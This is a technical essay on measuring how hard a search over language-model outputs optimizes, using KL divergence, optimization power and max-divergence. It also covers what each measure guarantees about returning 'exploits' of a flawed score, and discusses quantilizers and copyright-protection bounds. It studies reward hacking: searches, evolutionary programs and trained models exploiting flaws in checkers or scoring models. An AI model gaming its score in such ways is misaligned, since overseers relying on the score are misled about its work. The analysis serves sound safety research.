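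Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026), in *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, give an example of this in which the algorithm averages normally distributed measurements. The average is a deterministic function of the data, so the usual bound is infinite for every prior. They divided the data into blocks, held one block fixed, and averaged the algorithm's output distribution over the others. Because the output still varies with the other blocks, the averaged distribution is spread out and the divergence is finite. They stress that this is the same algorithm in averaged form, not a new one that uses only one block.

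### Best-of-n with very many samples

Best-of-n becomes deterministic as n grows. If the top-scoring output has base probability p*, the search returns it unless all n samples miss it, so it does so with probability 1 − (1 − p*)^n. As this probability approaches 1, the KL divergence approaches −log p*, the surprisal of the top-scoring output. In the two-output model, this limit is 0.693 nats, where the true divergence levelled off.

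A search can approach determinism unevenly as the number of samples, n, grows. In an example that Beirami and colleagues constructed, there are 200 outputs, of which the best has probability 1/100,000, the second-best 1/1,000 and the third-best 1/10. With 100 samples, the search usually returns the third-best output, and its KL divergence is 2.4 nats, compared with a surprisal of 2.3 nats for that output. With 10,000 samples, it usually returns the second-best, and the divergence is 7.0 nats, compared with a surprisal of 6.9. With ten million, it almost always returns the best, and the divergence and surprisal are both 11.5 nats. The search is therefore close to deterministic at all three values of n, but it favors a different output at each.

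Reaching the limit takes several times 1/p* samples, which is feasible for a search over a million plans but not for a 200-token text with a probability of 10^-87.

Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimator of the KL divergence that covers both small and large n. It needs only n and the base probability ε of the one output that the search returned. The estimator treats that output as if it were the top-scoring one, with the last stretch of the interval from 0 to 1, and treats everything to its left as slivers:

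d(ε) = (1 − ε)^n × [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − (1 − ε)^n) × log [(1 − (1 − ε)^n) / ε]

The first term covers the case where all n points land among the slivers, and the second covers the case where at least one lands in the last stretch. For the million plans, ε is 2^-20 whichever plan comes back, so every run gives the same estimate:

| n | Formula, in nats | Estimator, in nats | True KL divergence, in nats |
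|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 5.93 | 5.93 |
| 2^20 | 12.86 | 12.84 | 12.82 |
| 2^24 | 15.64 | 13.86 | 13.86 |

At n = 2^24, the best-of-n formula gives more than 13.86 nats, which is the value for a deterministic search and the maximum for any search over these plans. The estimator correctly levels off at that maximum.

With unequal probabilities, the estimate depends on which output the search returns. In the earlier example where the best of five outputs has probability 1/10,000, best-of-100 gives an estimate of 1.39 nats in about 99 runs out of 100 and 3.62 nats in the rest. The average, 1.41, agrees with the true value, but the estimate from a single run could be far from it. Beirami and colleagues proved that d(ε) is never below the true divergence when ε is the probability of the top-scoring output. They conjecture that the estimator's average is also never below it when ε is the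 probability of the returned output. This held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases, but they have not proved it.

When the surprisal of the returned output, −log ε, is far above log n, the estimate is practically the best-of-n formula, and the exact surprisal makes no difference. For best-of-1,024, the estimate is 5.93 nats whether the returned text has a surprisal of 200 nats or 5,000. The estimate equals the surprisal only when the surprisal is well below log n, so that the samples almost certainly include that output many times.

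### A stored random seed

Computer programs usually get their random numbers from a generator that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always produces the same sequence, and researchers often store the seed so that others can reproduce their results.

Suppose someone runs best-of-1,024 on the million plans with a stored seed. Every run draws the same 1,024 plans and returns the same one, so the search is deterministic and its KL divergence is 20 bits, compared with 8.56 bits without the stored seed. But the program still picks the best of 1,024 plans by the same score, and if nobody looked at any results before choosing the seed, the chance that the plan is an exploit is still about 1.6%. The KL divergence more than doubles even though nothing about the selection has changed, which is odd for a measure of extremity.

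To see where the extra bits come from, let q_s be the output distribution for a particular seed s, and let q be the average of these distributions over all seeds. For any seed and output,

log (q_s(x) / p(x)) = log (q(x) / p(x)) + log (q_s(x) / q(x))

because the q(x) terms cancel. Averaging over seeds and outputs gives

average KL(q_s‖p) = KL(q‖p) + I(S;X)

The last term is the *mutual information* between the seed S and the output X, which is how much, on average, knowing the seed tells us about the output. *Functional inequalities from the fundamental limits of Bayesian estimation* (2026) calls this equation the "golden formula". The equation still holds if we replace the seed with any other random quantity that influences the output.

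For best-of-1,024, the equation is 20 = 8.56 + 11.44. The search's preference for high scores accounts for 8.56 bits. The other 11.44 bits reflect which high-scoring plan this particular seed led to, which the score did not determine. Because the seed fully determines the output, the mutual information equals the entropy of q, and the equation becomes the earlier identity for average surprisal.

The same thing happens, less visibly, when Jinnai et al. and Ichihara et al. treat a candidate reply as the output of a policy that always returns it. This holds fixed all the randomness that went into sampling the reply, which is why the figures Jinnai et al. reported for plain samples were so far above the KL divergence of best-of-128.

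Averaging over a program's seeds can overstate the KL divergence for long texts. If the seed is a 32-bit number, the program can produce at most 2^32 different texts for a given prompt, so the mutual information is at most 32 bits. A 200-token sample at 1 nat per token has a surprisal of about 289 bits. By the equation, even plain sampling with no selection would then have a KL divergence of more than 250 bits from the base. The average therefore has to run over the ideal random numbers that the generator imitates, not the limited set of seeds that a particular program accepts.

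### Is a deterministic search extreme?

It is tempting to argue that a deterministic search is very extreme, because it has a very high KL divergence from the base and a high KL divergence means that a search is extreme.

A deterministic search usually has a high KL divergence when its outputs are long, but there are exceptions. If a model gives a particular answer to "What is the capital of France?" with probability 0.9, a search that always returns that answer has a KL divergence of only 0.15 bits.

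The weak step is inferring extremity from high divergence. A program that always returns plan number 1, without computing a score, has a KL divergence of 20 bits, the same as a program that ranks all million plans and returns the top one. If the numbering is unrelated to the score, plan number 1 has one chance in 65,536 of being an exploit, the same as a random plan, while the program that ranks every plan is certain to return an exploit.

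The golden formula can distinguish these two programs if we treat the number 1 as a seed, since the programmer could just as well have typed any other number up to 2^20. Averaged over those choices, the output distribution equals the base distribution, so the KL divergence between them is zero. All 20 bits are mutual information between the number typed and the resulting plan.

| Search | KL divergence as run, in bits | KL divergence after averaging, in bits | Mutual information, in bits | Chance of an exploit |
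|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank all plans, return the top one | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Best-of-1,024 with a stored seed | 20 | 8.56 | 11.44 | 1.6% |
| Always return plan number 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.0015% |

The last column gives the probabilities that someone would assign if they knew the procedure but had not yet seen what result the seed or the number produces.

Averaging does not help with *greedy decoding*, which builds a text by always taking the most probable next token. People often use it to get reproducible answers from a language model. Like the program that returns plan number 1, it is deterministic and ignores the score. For 100 tosses of the bent coin, it returns 100 heads, with a KL divergence of 15.2 bits. The divergence can be much larger for texts. If the chosen tokens have an average surprisal of 0.3 nats, a 200-token reply has a KL divergence of 60 nats. Best-of-n would need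 more than 10^26 samples to match that. Yet hardly anyone would call greedy decoding a more extreme search than best-of-n with a billion samples.

Greedy decoding, however, has no arbitrary number to average over. It selects for probable tokens, and its KL divergence is a fair measure of how much that changes the output distribution. But it doesn't select for the score, so it gives no particular reason to expect outputs that exploit the score's flaws. (Probable texts might happen to include such outputs, but the cause would then be the base model.) Even with the right averaging, KL divergence measures selection by any criterion, not only by the score.

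### Which randomness to average over

KL divergence measures selection only if q is an average over everything that was fixed without regard to the score or any other selection criterion. This includes the random numbers used in sampling, whether or not they were stored, and arbitrary constants like the number 1.

The score has to stay fixed. If we averaged over scores as well, with every ranking of the million plans equally likely, any plan would be equally likely to rank first. Even the program that ranks every plan and returns the top one would then have a KL divergence of zero. The mutual information between the score and the output would be the full 20 bits, and in this case that is the selection we wanted to measure.

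Learning theory uses the equation in this second way. In *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007), the training data take the place of the seed. A learning algorithm selects a model by how well it fits those data, so the mutual information between the data and the model is unavoidable. The other term, the KL divergence of the averaged distribution from the prior, is the excess from not having chosen the best prior. In a search with a stored seed, the two terms swap roles because the seed doesn't affect how outputs are scored.

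A stored seed is irrelevant to the KL divergence only if nobody chose it for its results. Suppose a researcher runs plain sampling with 1,024 different seeds, keeps the seed whose plan scored best, and publishes a program that draws one plan with that seed. Averaging over all possible seeds, as for plain sampling, gives a KL divergence of zero, which is wrong because the researcher has carried out best-of-1,024 by hand. The correct average runs over the possible sets of 1,024 seeds the researcher might have tried, counts the choice among them as part of the search, and gives 8.56 bits. Calculating the KL divergence therefore requires knowing how the seed was chosen, because the program and its seed would look the same if the researcher had picked the seed arbitrarily.

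## How often the base would have scored as well

A stored seed can hide how much searching went into a plan, but anyone can check the plan's score. *Optimization power* converts that score into a probability. It is minus the logarithm of the chance that one base sample scores at least as well as the returned output x:

optimization power of x = −log p(score ≥ score of x)

Surprisal uses only the probability of x, while optimization power uses the total probability of everything that scores at least as well as x. Among the million equally likely plans, the k-th best has 20 − log₂ k bits of optimization power. The top plan has 20 bits, a plan in the middle has 1 and the worst has none. The sixteen exploits are the plans with 16 bits or more.

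### From counting outcomes to a default distribution

Yudkowsky (2008) proposed the measure in *Measuring Optimization Power*, a blog post about intelligence in general. It applies to anything that pushes the world toward some outcomes over others. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way to measure the size of a set of outcomes, such as counting when the set is finite. The measure is the fraction of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, converted to bits. For example, a play at least as good as Shakespeare's has a large value, because producing one by randomly reordering a book's letters would take far more than a trillion tries. The post also extends the measure to plans, based on how improbably high a plan's expected value is among all possible plans. The version used here replaces expected value with the score.

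Counting treats all outcomes as equally likely, which they rarely are. *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (Altair, 2012) replaced the count with a probability distribution over what would happen without the optimizer. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott, 2023) calls this the default distribution. In its example, the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 2 bits because two of the eight are at least as good.

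MacDermott also defined the optimization power of an action whose result is uncertain, as the average over the outcomes it might lead to. For a search, this is the average over the outputs it returns:

mean optimization power = Σ q(x) × (optimization power of x)

So there is a figure for each output, as with surprisal, and a figure for the whole procedure, as with KL divergence.

### The largest of n exponential variables

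Suppose again that each output has only a tiny share of the base distribution's probability. A sample from the base has more than t nats of optimization power if its score is in the top e^−t of the base, which happens with probability e^−t. Its optimization power therefore has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 nat, or 1.44 bits, whatever the base distribution and scoring function.

Under best-of-n, the optimization power is therefore the largest of n independent exponential variables. Mroueh used this fact, which goes back to Alfréd Rényi's 1953 work, to derive the best-of-n formula for KL divergence.

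To find the mean, imagine n light bulbs whose lifetimes are exponential and average one year. An exponential lifetime has no memory, so a bulb that still works is as good as new. While k bulbs are working, the next failure takes 1/k of a year on average. The last bulb therefore fails, on average, after

1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/2 + 1

years. This sum is the nth harmonic number, which is about log n + 0.58. For n = 1,024 it is 7.51 nats, or 10.83 bits.

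Optimization power varies a good deal between runs. For large n, the probability that it is below log n + z approaches exp(−e^−z), which is the Gumbel distribution. This distribution peaks at log n, has a long tail on the high side, and has a standard deviation of 1.28 nats however large n is. With n = 1,024, nine runs in ten fall between 8.4 and 14.3 bits. In the million-plan example, the danger comes from the long tail, because the exploits start at 16 bits.

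The KL divergence is about log n − 1, so mean optimization power exceeds it by about 1.58 nats (2.3 bits). Both rise by about one bit each time n doubles. They differ because an output's log-ratio can't exceed log n, while its optimization power has no such limit. Under best-of-1,024, the top plan, an exploit, has a log-ratio of 10 bits and an optimization power of 20 bits. The plan ranked hundredth, which is honest, has a log-ratio of 9.86 bits and an optimization power of 13.4 bits. The log-ratio therefore differs little between the two plans, while the optimization power differs by 6.6 bits.

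Judging whether a search produced an output requires the log-ratio, while optimization power measures how far up the ranking the output is. Yudkowsky suggested that high optimization power is evidence that an optimizer was at work, but a commenter on the post objected that this repeats a fallacy behind p-values. If every optimizer one might meet achieves at least 100 bits, an outcome with 10 bits is evidence *against* an optimizer, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter is right. For example, an output with 3 bits of optimization power is better than seven-eighths of the base, but best-of-1,024 almost never returns anything that poor, so its log-ratio is about −187 bits.

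### Four searches compared

The four searches below all work on the million plans.

| Search | Surprisal, in bits | KL divergence, in bits | Mean optimization power, in bits | Chance of an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 20 | 0 | 1.44 | 0.0015% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 20 | 8.56 | 10.83 | 1.55% |
| Rank all plans, return the top one | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Always return plan number 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.44 | 0.0015% |

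The last row assumes the numbering is unrelated to the score, and its final two figures are averages over the possible numberings.

Mean optimization power ranks the four searches by risk and, unlike KL divergence, doesn't require averaging over arbitrary constants. This works because a plan that nobody selected for its score will usually have an ordinary score. A random draw has a mean of 1.44 bits rather than zero, because even a random plan scores at least as well as some of the others.

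Mean optimization power can still understate how likely a search is to return an exploit. Suppose a search returns the top plan in 1.55% of runs and a random plan in the rest. It is as likely as best-of-1,024 to return an exploit, but its mean optimization power is only 1.73 bits. This problem goes away after a run, because the returned plan has its own optimization power.

The obvious way to measure that figure is to draw fresh samples from the base and count how many score at least as well. A decent estimate takes several thousand samples for an output with 10 bits and several million for one with 20 bits. The other candidates in a best-of-n run don't help, because the winner is chosen for beating all of them.

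### Why the score can be enough

Some searches draw independent candidates from the base and choose which one to return using only their scores. Best-of-n does this, and so does drawing until a candidate's score passes a threshold. Among outputs with a given score, such a search returns each one in the same proportion as the base does.

To see why, split the drawing of a candidate into two stages. First draw its score, with the probability that the base gives to that score. Then draw a text from among the base's texts with that score. The result has the same distribution as an ordinary base sample. Since the search uses only the scores, it can finish choosing before anyone carries out the second stage. The text of the chosen candidate then comes from the base's texts with that score, however many candidates there were and however badly the others did. In symbols, for a score s,

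q(x | s) = p(x | s)

The probability of an exploit, given the score, is therefore the same for the search as for the base. Let r(s) be the fraction of exploits among base outputs with score s. The overall risk of a search is the average of r(s) over the scores it returns. The number of samples and the KL divergence affect the risk only by changing which scores it returns. For a fixed base, a higher score means a higher optimization power, so either can serve as the measure.

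Mroueh extends the bound on best-of-n to scores with ties by assuming the equation above. The two-stage argument proves the equation for best-of-n if the search breaks ties without looking at the texts. The equation would fail if, for example, the search always picked the shortest of the tied texts.

Suppose now that the score for each of the million plans is only pass or fail. Of the 1,024 plans that pass, sixteen are exploits, so a single random draw that passes has a 1.56% chance of being an exploit. Best-of-1,024 returns a passing plan in 63% of runs and best-of-10,000 in nearly all of them, but a passing plan from either still has a 1.56% chance of being an exploit. Extra samples make a pass more likely, but they can't raise the share of passing plans that are honest above 98.4%. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) cites a result by Agrawal and colleagues that false positives from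 a scoring model put this kind of ceiling on best-of-n.

This is consistent with the earlier point that a larger n favours candidates with large errors, because a larger n also produces higher scores, and the higher score already accounts for the larger expected error. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the case where the score is the true quality plus an independent error and both are normally distributed. If the two have equal variance and average zero, the expected quality is half the score. An output that scores 4 then has an expected quality of 2, whether it was the first sample or the best of 60,000.

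When every output has a different score, the equation is trivially true because the score identifies the output. The useful version then applies to narrow ranges of scores. Between ranks 1,000 and 1,100 of the million plans, the log-ratio under best-of-1,024 changes by 0.14 bits, so the search returns those hundred plans in nearly the same proportions as the base.

Training a model to score well is a harder case. According to Mroueh, training with a penalty on KL divergence would ideally produce the base distribution with each output's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its score. That distribution satisfies the equation exactly. But real training changes a model's weights step by step, and making one high-scoring text more probable also changes the probabilities of similar texts, whatever their scores.

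As Gao and colleagues warned, KL divergence is a poor basis for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. When they plotted true quality, as judged by a large "gold" scoring model, against the score from a smaller proxy, the two methods looked much more alike, as one would expect if the score carries most of the information about risk. But the proxy score alone was not quite enough to predict true quality. At first, reinforcement learning needed a higher proxy score to reach the same true quality, but its true quality later peaked at a higher level.

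### Searches that score unfinished work

Many searches score unfinished outputs. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a common one, step-level beam search, for solving mathematical problems. The model writes several candidate first steps, a scoring model rates them, and the search extends only the best. If the search keeps two of eight candidates, for example, the model writes four different continuations of each, and the search again keeps the best two of the eight. This repeats until the solutions are complete.

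The two-stage argument fails here because the search evaluates partial text before the final score exists. In the pass-or-fail example, suppose the sixteen exploits all begin with step B and the 1,008 honest passing plans all begin with something else. If the scoring model gives B the highest score, the search discards every other beginning, so any passing plan it returns is an exploit. If B scores low, the search discards it and returns no exploits. A passing plan has 10 bits of optimization power in both cases. If the search evaluated only finished plans, a passing plan would have a 1.56% chance of being an exploit.

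The search can also miss the best output. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs an example in which beam search discards every partial output with the right first step by the halfway point, unless it keeps exponentially many partial outputs. For outputs of 40 steps, keeping 524,288 would not be enough, and the final reward would be about two millionths, although far better outputs exist. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* studies when a wider beam makes results worse and attributes this to overestimation by the scoring model. An overrated step matters more in a tree search than an overrated answer in best-of-n, because all later steps build on it.

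Evolutionary searches such as AlphaEvolve have a similar problem. If an early program scores well by exploiting a flaw in the checker, the search copies and alters it, and many later candidates inherit the exploit. Two programs with the same final score can therefore carry very different risks, depending on their ancestors. The argument still holds within a single round if we take the base to be the distribution of altered copies of that round's parents. We would then need to know those parents, as well as the score, to judge the winner.

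KL divergence can detect some of this. Since an output's probability is the probability of its score times the probability of the output given that score, the log-ratio splits into two parts, and averaging them gives

KL(q‖p) = KL between the score distributions + average KL within a score

The last term is zero for a search that selects by score alone. If the beam search that prefers B returns each of the sixteen exploits equally often, its KL divergence is 16 bits. Of these, 10 come from passing and 6 from selection among plans that all pass. The extra 6 bits indicate that the search selected for something besides the final score, but not whether it favored exploits or honest plans. A search that returned only sixteen particular honest plans, each equally often, would also have a KL divergence of 16 bits.

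### Objections to the measure

Altair's main worry was the default distribution, which describes what the world would look like "in the absence of" an optimizer. This could mean that the optimizer never existed, or that it exists and does nothing, and both are hard to imagine for something like evolution or a forest fire. A commenter on MacDermott's post went further and called the choice of default "the entire problem", because getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and all of that difference has to come from the default. Another comment in the same discussion proposed an experiment in which a room-tidying robot is measured by setting up the messy room twice and putting the robot in only once. If the room would have become tidy by itself with probability 1/2,048, the robot has 11 bits.

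That experiment is easy for a search over a language model's outputs, since one can sample from the model and skip the selection. The result still depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings. If new settings removed the worse-scoring half of the million plans, the optimization power of every remaining plan would fall by one bit, even though the plans themselves were unchanged. Optimization power measured against different bases is therefore not comparable. The problem is more serious if earlier training has already pushed the base toward high scores, because exploits may then be common at low optimization power.

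Others have objected that the measure ignores how hard a result was to reach. In the comments on Armstrong's (2012) question *How to measure optimisation power*, one person compared two puzzles. The first, finding the number that gives a required sum when added to a known number, takes a single subtraction. The second is finding values that make a complicated logical formula true, and nobody knows a method for this that is always fast. The chance of guessing a solution can be the same for both puzzles, in which case solving either one takes the same optimization power. Another commenter complained that the measure gives the maximum score to exhaustive search, which they called a "brain-dead algorithm".

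Yudkowsky accepts that effort is separate and says that a measure of how impressive a solution is would need to be more complicated. For the risk of exploits, giving exhaustive search the highest value seems right to me to the extent that high scores are suspect, since ranking all million plans is certain to return an exploit and takes no cleverness. By the two-stage argument, effort makes no difference when a search selects by the final score alone. Effort can matter in tree and evolutionary searches, but the important thing there is which candidates the search discarded, and a count of its steps would not include that information.

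Armstrong himself objected that the measure shows how hard a solution would be to find by chance but not how good it is. He argued that a solution ten thousand bits harder to find but only slightly better than a human one is nothing to fear. Altair also noted that the measure uses only the order of the outcomes and ignores how far apart they are. If base scores are normally distributed, an output with 10 bits is 3.1 standard deviations above the average and one with 20 bits is 4.8, so doubling the bits does not double the improvement. But a small improvement in the score can still come from an exploit, so Armstrong's reassurance doesn't apply when the specification is flawed.

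Optimization power does not determine r(s), the fraction of outputs at each score that are exploits. If someone repairs the specification so that the exploits rank last, the KL divergence and mean optimization power of best-of-1,024 both stay the same. When a search selects by score alone, people can estimate r(s) by examining outputs with that score, whether those outputs came from plain sampling or best-of-n. A thousand plain samples seldom include anything much above 10 bits, so best-of-n is a convenient way to collect high-scoring examples. Estimates for scores higher than any collected must be extrapolated, and they would miss a flaw that only the very best-scoring plans exploit.

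## What each measure guarantees about the chance of an exploit

Examining outputs can miss some exploits, so a guarantee that holds wherever the exploits rank would be useful. If exploits are rare under the base distribution and a search stays close to that distribution, the search should rarely return one. How rarely depends on how closeness is measured.

Let b be the probability that a sample from the base is an exploit, and let a be the probability that the search returns an exploit. The examples use natural logarithms and b = 10^-6, or one sample in a million.

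### Bounds from three divergences

To get a limit from KL divergence, replace every output with one of two labels, "exploit" or "honest". By the data-processing inequality, which Mroueh used for the best-of-n formula, relabelling cannot increase the divergence, so

KL(q‖p) ≥ a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The right-hand side equals a log(1/b) + (1 − a) log(1/(1 − b)), minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a. The term with 1 − b is never negative, and the entropy of a coin is at most log 2. Dropping the one and replacing the other with log 2 gives KL ≥ a log(1/b) − log 2, or

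a ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/b)

For a search with a KL divergence of 5 nats, this is 5.69/13.82, or 41%.

That is a weak guarantee for something that happens once in a million base samples. It is weak because b appears only inside a logarithm. If exploits were a million times rarer, with b = 10^-12, the limit would fall only to 21%. The guarantee is also weak for best-of-2, which has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats. The two-label inequality then guarantees only that a is below about 2.1%, although the chance that two samples contain an exploit is at most 0.0002%.

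*Chi-squared divergence* penalizes large ratios more heavily:

χ²(q‖p) = Σ p(x) × (q(x)/p(x) − 1)²

Expanding the square shows that 1 + χ² is the sum of q(x)²/p(x), which is the average of q(x)/p(x) over the outputs the search returns. KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, so a few very large ratios affect it much less.

The bound comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the sums of the squared factors. Write q(x) as √p(x) times q(x)/√p(x) and add up over the exploits:

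a² ≤ b × (sum of q(x)²/p(x) over exploits) ≤ b × (1 + χ²)

Hence a ≤ √(b(1 + χ²)). The base rate b is now under a square root, so making exploits a hundred times rarer lowers the limit on a by a factor of ten.

Max-divergence gives the simplest proof. If the largest log-ratio is k, then q(x) ≤ e^k p(x) for every output, and adding this up over the exploits gives

a ≤ e^k × b

Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample. If a single sample has probability b of being an exploit, best-of-n therefore returns an exploit with probability at most n times b.

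### Three searches with a KL divergence of 5 nats

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* as a safer alternative to a program that always takes the highest-scoring action. *New paper* (2015), an announcement of her work by MIRI, the research institute that employed her, describes a 0.1-quantilizer as picking a random action from the top 10% of a base distribution, ranked by expected utility. If actions are ranked by score instead, this is the same as drawing from the base until a sample passes a threshold that a chosen fraction of the base passes. If that fraction is e^-5, about 0.67%, the KL divergence is 5 nats. Everything the quantilizer can return is then 148 times as probable as under the base, so if the base has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an exploit, the quantilizer's chance is at most 0.015%.

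Best-of-403 also has a KL divergence of 5 nats. Its limit from max-divergence is 403 in a million, or 0.04%.

A mixture can have the same divergence and be far more dangerous. Suppose a search returns a random exploit in 41.1% of runs and a sample from the base distribution in the rest. The log-ratio is 12.93 nats for every exploit and −0.53 nats for every other output, so the divergence, which is the average log-ratio over the search's outputs, is again 5 nats.

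| Search | Limit from KL | Limit from chi-squared | Limit from max-divergence | Chance if exploits score highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, top 0.67% | 41.2% | 1.2% | 0.015% | 0.015% |
| Best-of-403 | 41.2% | 1.4% | 0.040% | 0.040% |
| Mixture | 41.2% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 41.1% |

The mixture's chance of an exploit is within a tenth of a percentage point of the KL limit, so no proof could lower that limit by more than that. Someone who knows only that a search has a KL divergence of 5 nats can't exclude a 41% chance of an exploit. Best-of-n couldn't turn into this mixture by accident, because the mixture needs a way of finding exploits other than drawing them from the base. Training can provide one. A model that happens to find an exploit and is rewarded for it may go on to produce it in a large share of its answers.

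The chi-squared figure for best-of-403 uses Mroueh's result that best-of-n has a chi-squared divergence of at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is 200.8 for n = 403. Mroueh also bounds the Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order. The divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of 1 + χ², and the divergence of infinite order is the max-divergence. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument extends to any order above 1. For best-of-403, order 10 limits the chance of an exploit to 0.07%, already close to the 0.04% from infinite order.

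Max-divergence does not always give the lowest limit, however. The earlier search that returned an ordinary base sample in 99 runs out of 100, and a text with a surprisal of 200 nats in the other, has a max-divergence of 195 nats. Multiplying one in a million by e^195 gives a number far above 1, so max-divergence gives no useful limit, and neither does chi-squared. The search's KL divergence is only 1.94 nats, because it is an average and the improbable text appears in only 1% of runs. This still guarantees that the chance of an exploit is below 19%. The true chance is about 1% if the improbable text is an exploit.

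### What quantilizers can and can't limit

The max-divergence bound limits the average harm a search does, as well as its chance of producing an exploit. Suppose each output does some non-negative amount of harm. Multiplying q(x) ≤ e^k p(x) by the harm and adding up over all outputs shows that the search does at most e^k times as much harm, on average, as the base. This holds even if nobody knows which outputs are harmful. For a 0.1-quantilizer e^k is 10, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is 100, as MIRI reports from Taylor's paper.

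Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal for this kind of guarantee. If a search may make no output more than ten times as probable as under the base, it gets the highest average score by raising the best outputs to ten times their base probability and continuing down the ranking until the probabilities add to one. This search is a 0.1-quantilizer, and it also has the lowest max-divergence of any search with the same KL divergence. KL divergence is the average log probability ratio over the search's outputs and max-divergence is the maximum, so max-divergence can't be lower than KL divergence, and the two are equal only if every ratio is the same, as in a quantilizer.

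The same argument gives a modest guarantee for optimization power. Among base outputs that score at least as well as a given output, the fraction of exploits is at most b times the exponential of that output's optimization power in nats. In the million-plan example, b is 2^-16, so exploits make up at most 2^-6, or 1.56%, of the plans with at least 10 bits. These are the top 1,024 plans, and their actual share of exploits is exactly 1.56%. But this is an average over all of those plans, and the one the search returns may be one of the sixteen exploits at the very top.

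*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three simple computer games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot's score depended on how far it leaned forward, although the true aim was to travel and stay upright. Human players supplied the base distribution, and the quantilizers learned to imitate only the players' highest-scoring attempts. In all three games, the quantilizers did better on the true objective than programs trained to maximize the flawed score. The 0.01-quantilizer also clearly did better than plain imitation of all the attempts in the hopping robot game, but in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

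Those experiments don't test the guarantee very directly. The quantilizers had only a few hundred or a few thousand human attempts to learn from, and they imitated the best ones imperfectly. They also did not do best on video pinball, the only game for which the theory offered a guarantee. The tests do suggest that stopping short of the maximum can avoid some exploits, even with a crude approximation to the theory.

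The guarantee also weakens over repeated decisions. A program that takes the top eighth at each of two steps can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as probable as the base would. Over twenty steps the factor is 8^20, about 10^18. If harm comes only from the whole sequence, a small divergence at each step guarantees very little. One could quantilize whole sequences instead, but sampling and ranking them may be impractical. MIRI lists repeated games among the cases where ordinary quantilizers work badly, along with base distributions whose ordinary actions often turn out very well or very badly.

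A deterministic search over a continuous range of actions has infinite divergence, so the divergence puts no limit on the chance of an exploit. Carey points out that always choosing one exact action from such a range can be arbitrarily bad in the worst case. This includes programs that choose the action with the best weighted sum of score and similarity to human behaviour.

### The same choice in copyright protection

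The choice between an average and a maximum also comes up when people try to stop language models from reproducing copyrighted texts. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model with a "safe" one trained without access to a given work. The safe model plays the part of the base, and an output substantially similar to the work plays the part of an exploit. The safe model could normally produce such an output only by accident, so b should shrink exponentially with the length of the work. (One exception is a prompt that contains the work and asks the model to repeat it.)

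The paper's max-divergence bound is the same as the one above, but expressed in bits. If the model makes no output more than 2^k times as probable as the safe model does, its chance of copying is at most 2^k times b.

For KL divergence they needed an extra assumption, that the log-ratio is *concentrated*. This means that, except with probability δ, it lies within a fraction ε of its average. If the KL divergence is at most k bits, then

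a ≤ 2^((1 + ε)k) × b + δ

This is because the max-divergence argument covers every exploit with a log-ratio of at most (1 + ε)k, and the search returns outputs with a higher log-ratio at most a fraction δ of the time. The argument needs only this limit on high log-ratios, since log-ratios far below the average don't weaken it.

This explains why the three searches with the same KL divergence differ so much. The quantilizer's log-ratio is always 5 nats, so both ε and δ can be zero. For best-of-403, the log-ratio never exceeds 6 nats, so ε = 0.2 is enough, with δ = 0 on the high side, and the limit is again 0.04%. For the mixture, the log-ratio is 12.93 nats in 41.1% of runs. The limit is about 41% whether one makes ε large enough to include those runs or counts them in δ. KL divergence is therefore a good guide to the risk when one also knows that the log-ratio seldom rises far above its average,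 which KL divergence alone doesn't show.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) implements such a limit. It generates text with two models, a capable one that may have memorized copyrighted books and a safe one trained on openly licensed text. At each token it blends the two models' probabilities, giving the safe model as much weight as needed to stay within a KL budget. The divergences at successive tokens add up, so limiting their total limits the divergence of the whole text. Tokens on which the models agree use little of the budget, and the system saves the rest for later tokens.

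The bound from a KL budget can be loose in theory. Suppose the safe model would write a certain passage with probability e^-200, and the total budget is 20 nats, or 0.1 nats per token over 200 tokens. The KL bound then limits the chance of copying the passage only to about 10%, whereas a max-divergence bound of 20 nats would limit it to e^-180, or about 10^-78.

In practice the KL version worked much better than that comparison suggests. Across six pairs of models, it closed up to 75% of the measured gap in copying between the capable and the safe model, while keeping most of the capable model's fluency and factual accuracy. Blending two models' probabilities is probably less likely to concentrate on one memorized passage than a process rewarded for finding it. He and colleagues also tried limiting max-divergence, which they describe as giving a "worst-case" rather than an "average-case"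 guarantee. For the same reduction in copying, this version was more fluent but less factually accurate, so the stronger guarantee did not cause a large overall loss of quality in their tests. Both guarantees depend on the safe model being free of copyrighted material, and He and colleagues stress that neither is a legal certificate.

Even the limit from max-divergence applies to one answer at a time. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) constructs models that satisfy the condition of Vyas and colleagues with arbitrarily small k, yet a user who asks enough questions can recover their entire training data. The safe model produces only random bits. Each answer can deviate slightly from random in a way that depends on the training data, and a user can reconstruct the text by combining many answers. Cohen notes that the condition may still protect people in many ordinary settings.

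The chance of at least one exploit also grows with the number of times a search is run, even if the runs are independent. The 0.67% quantilizer returns an exploit in at most 0.015% of runs, but over 1,000 runs the chance of at least one could reach 14%, compared with 0.1% for 1,000 plain base samples.

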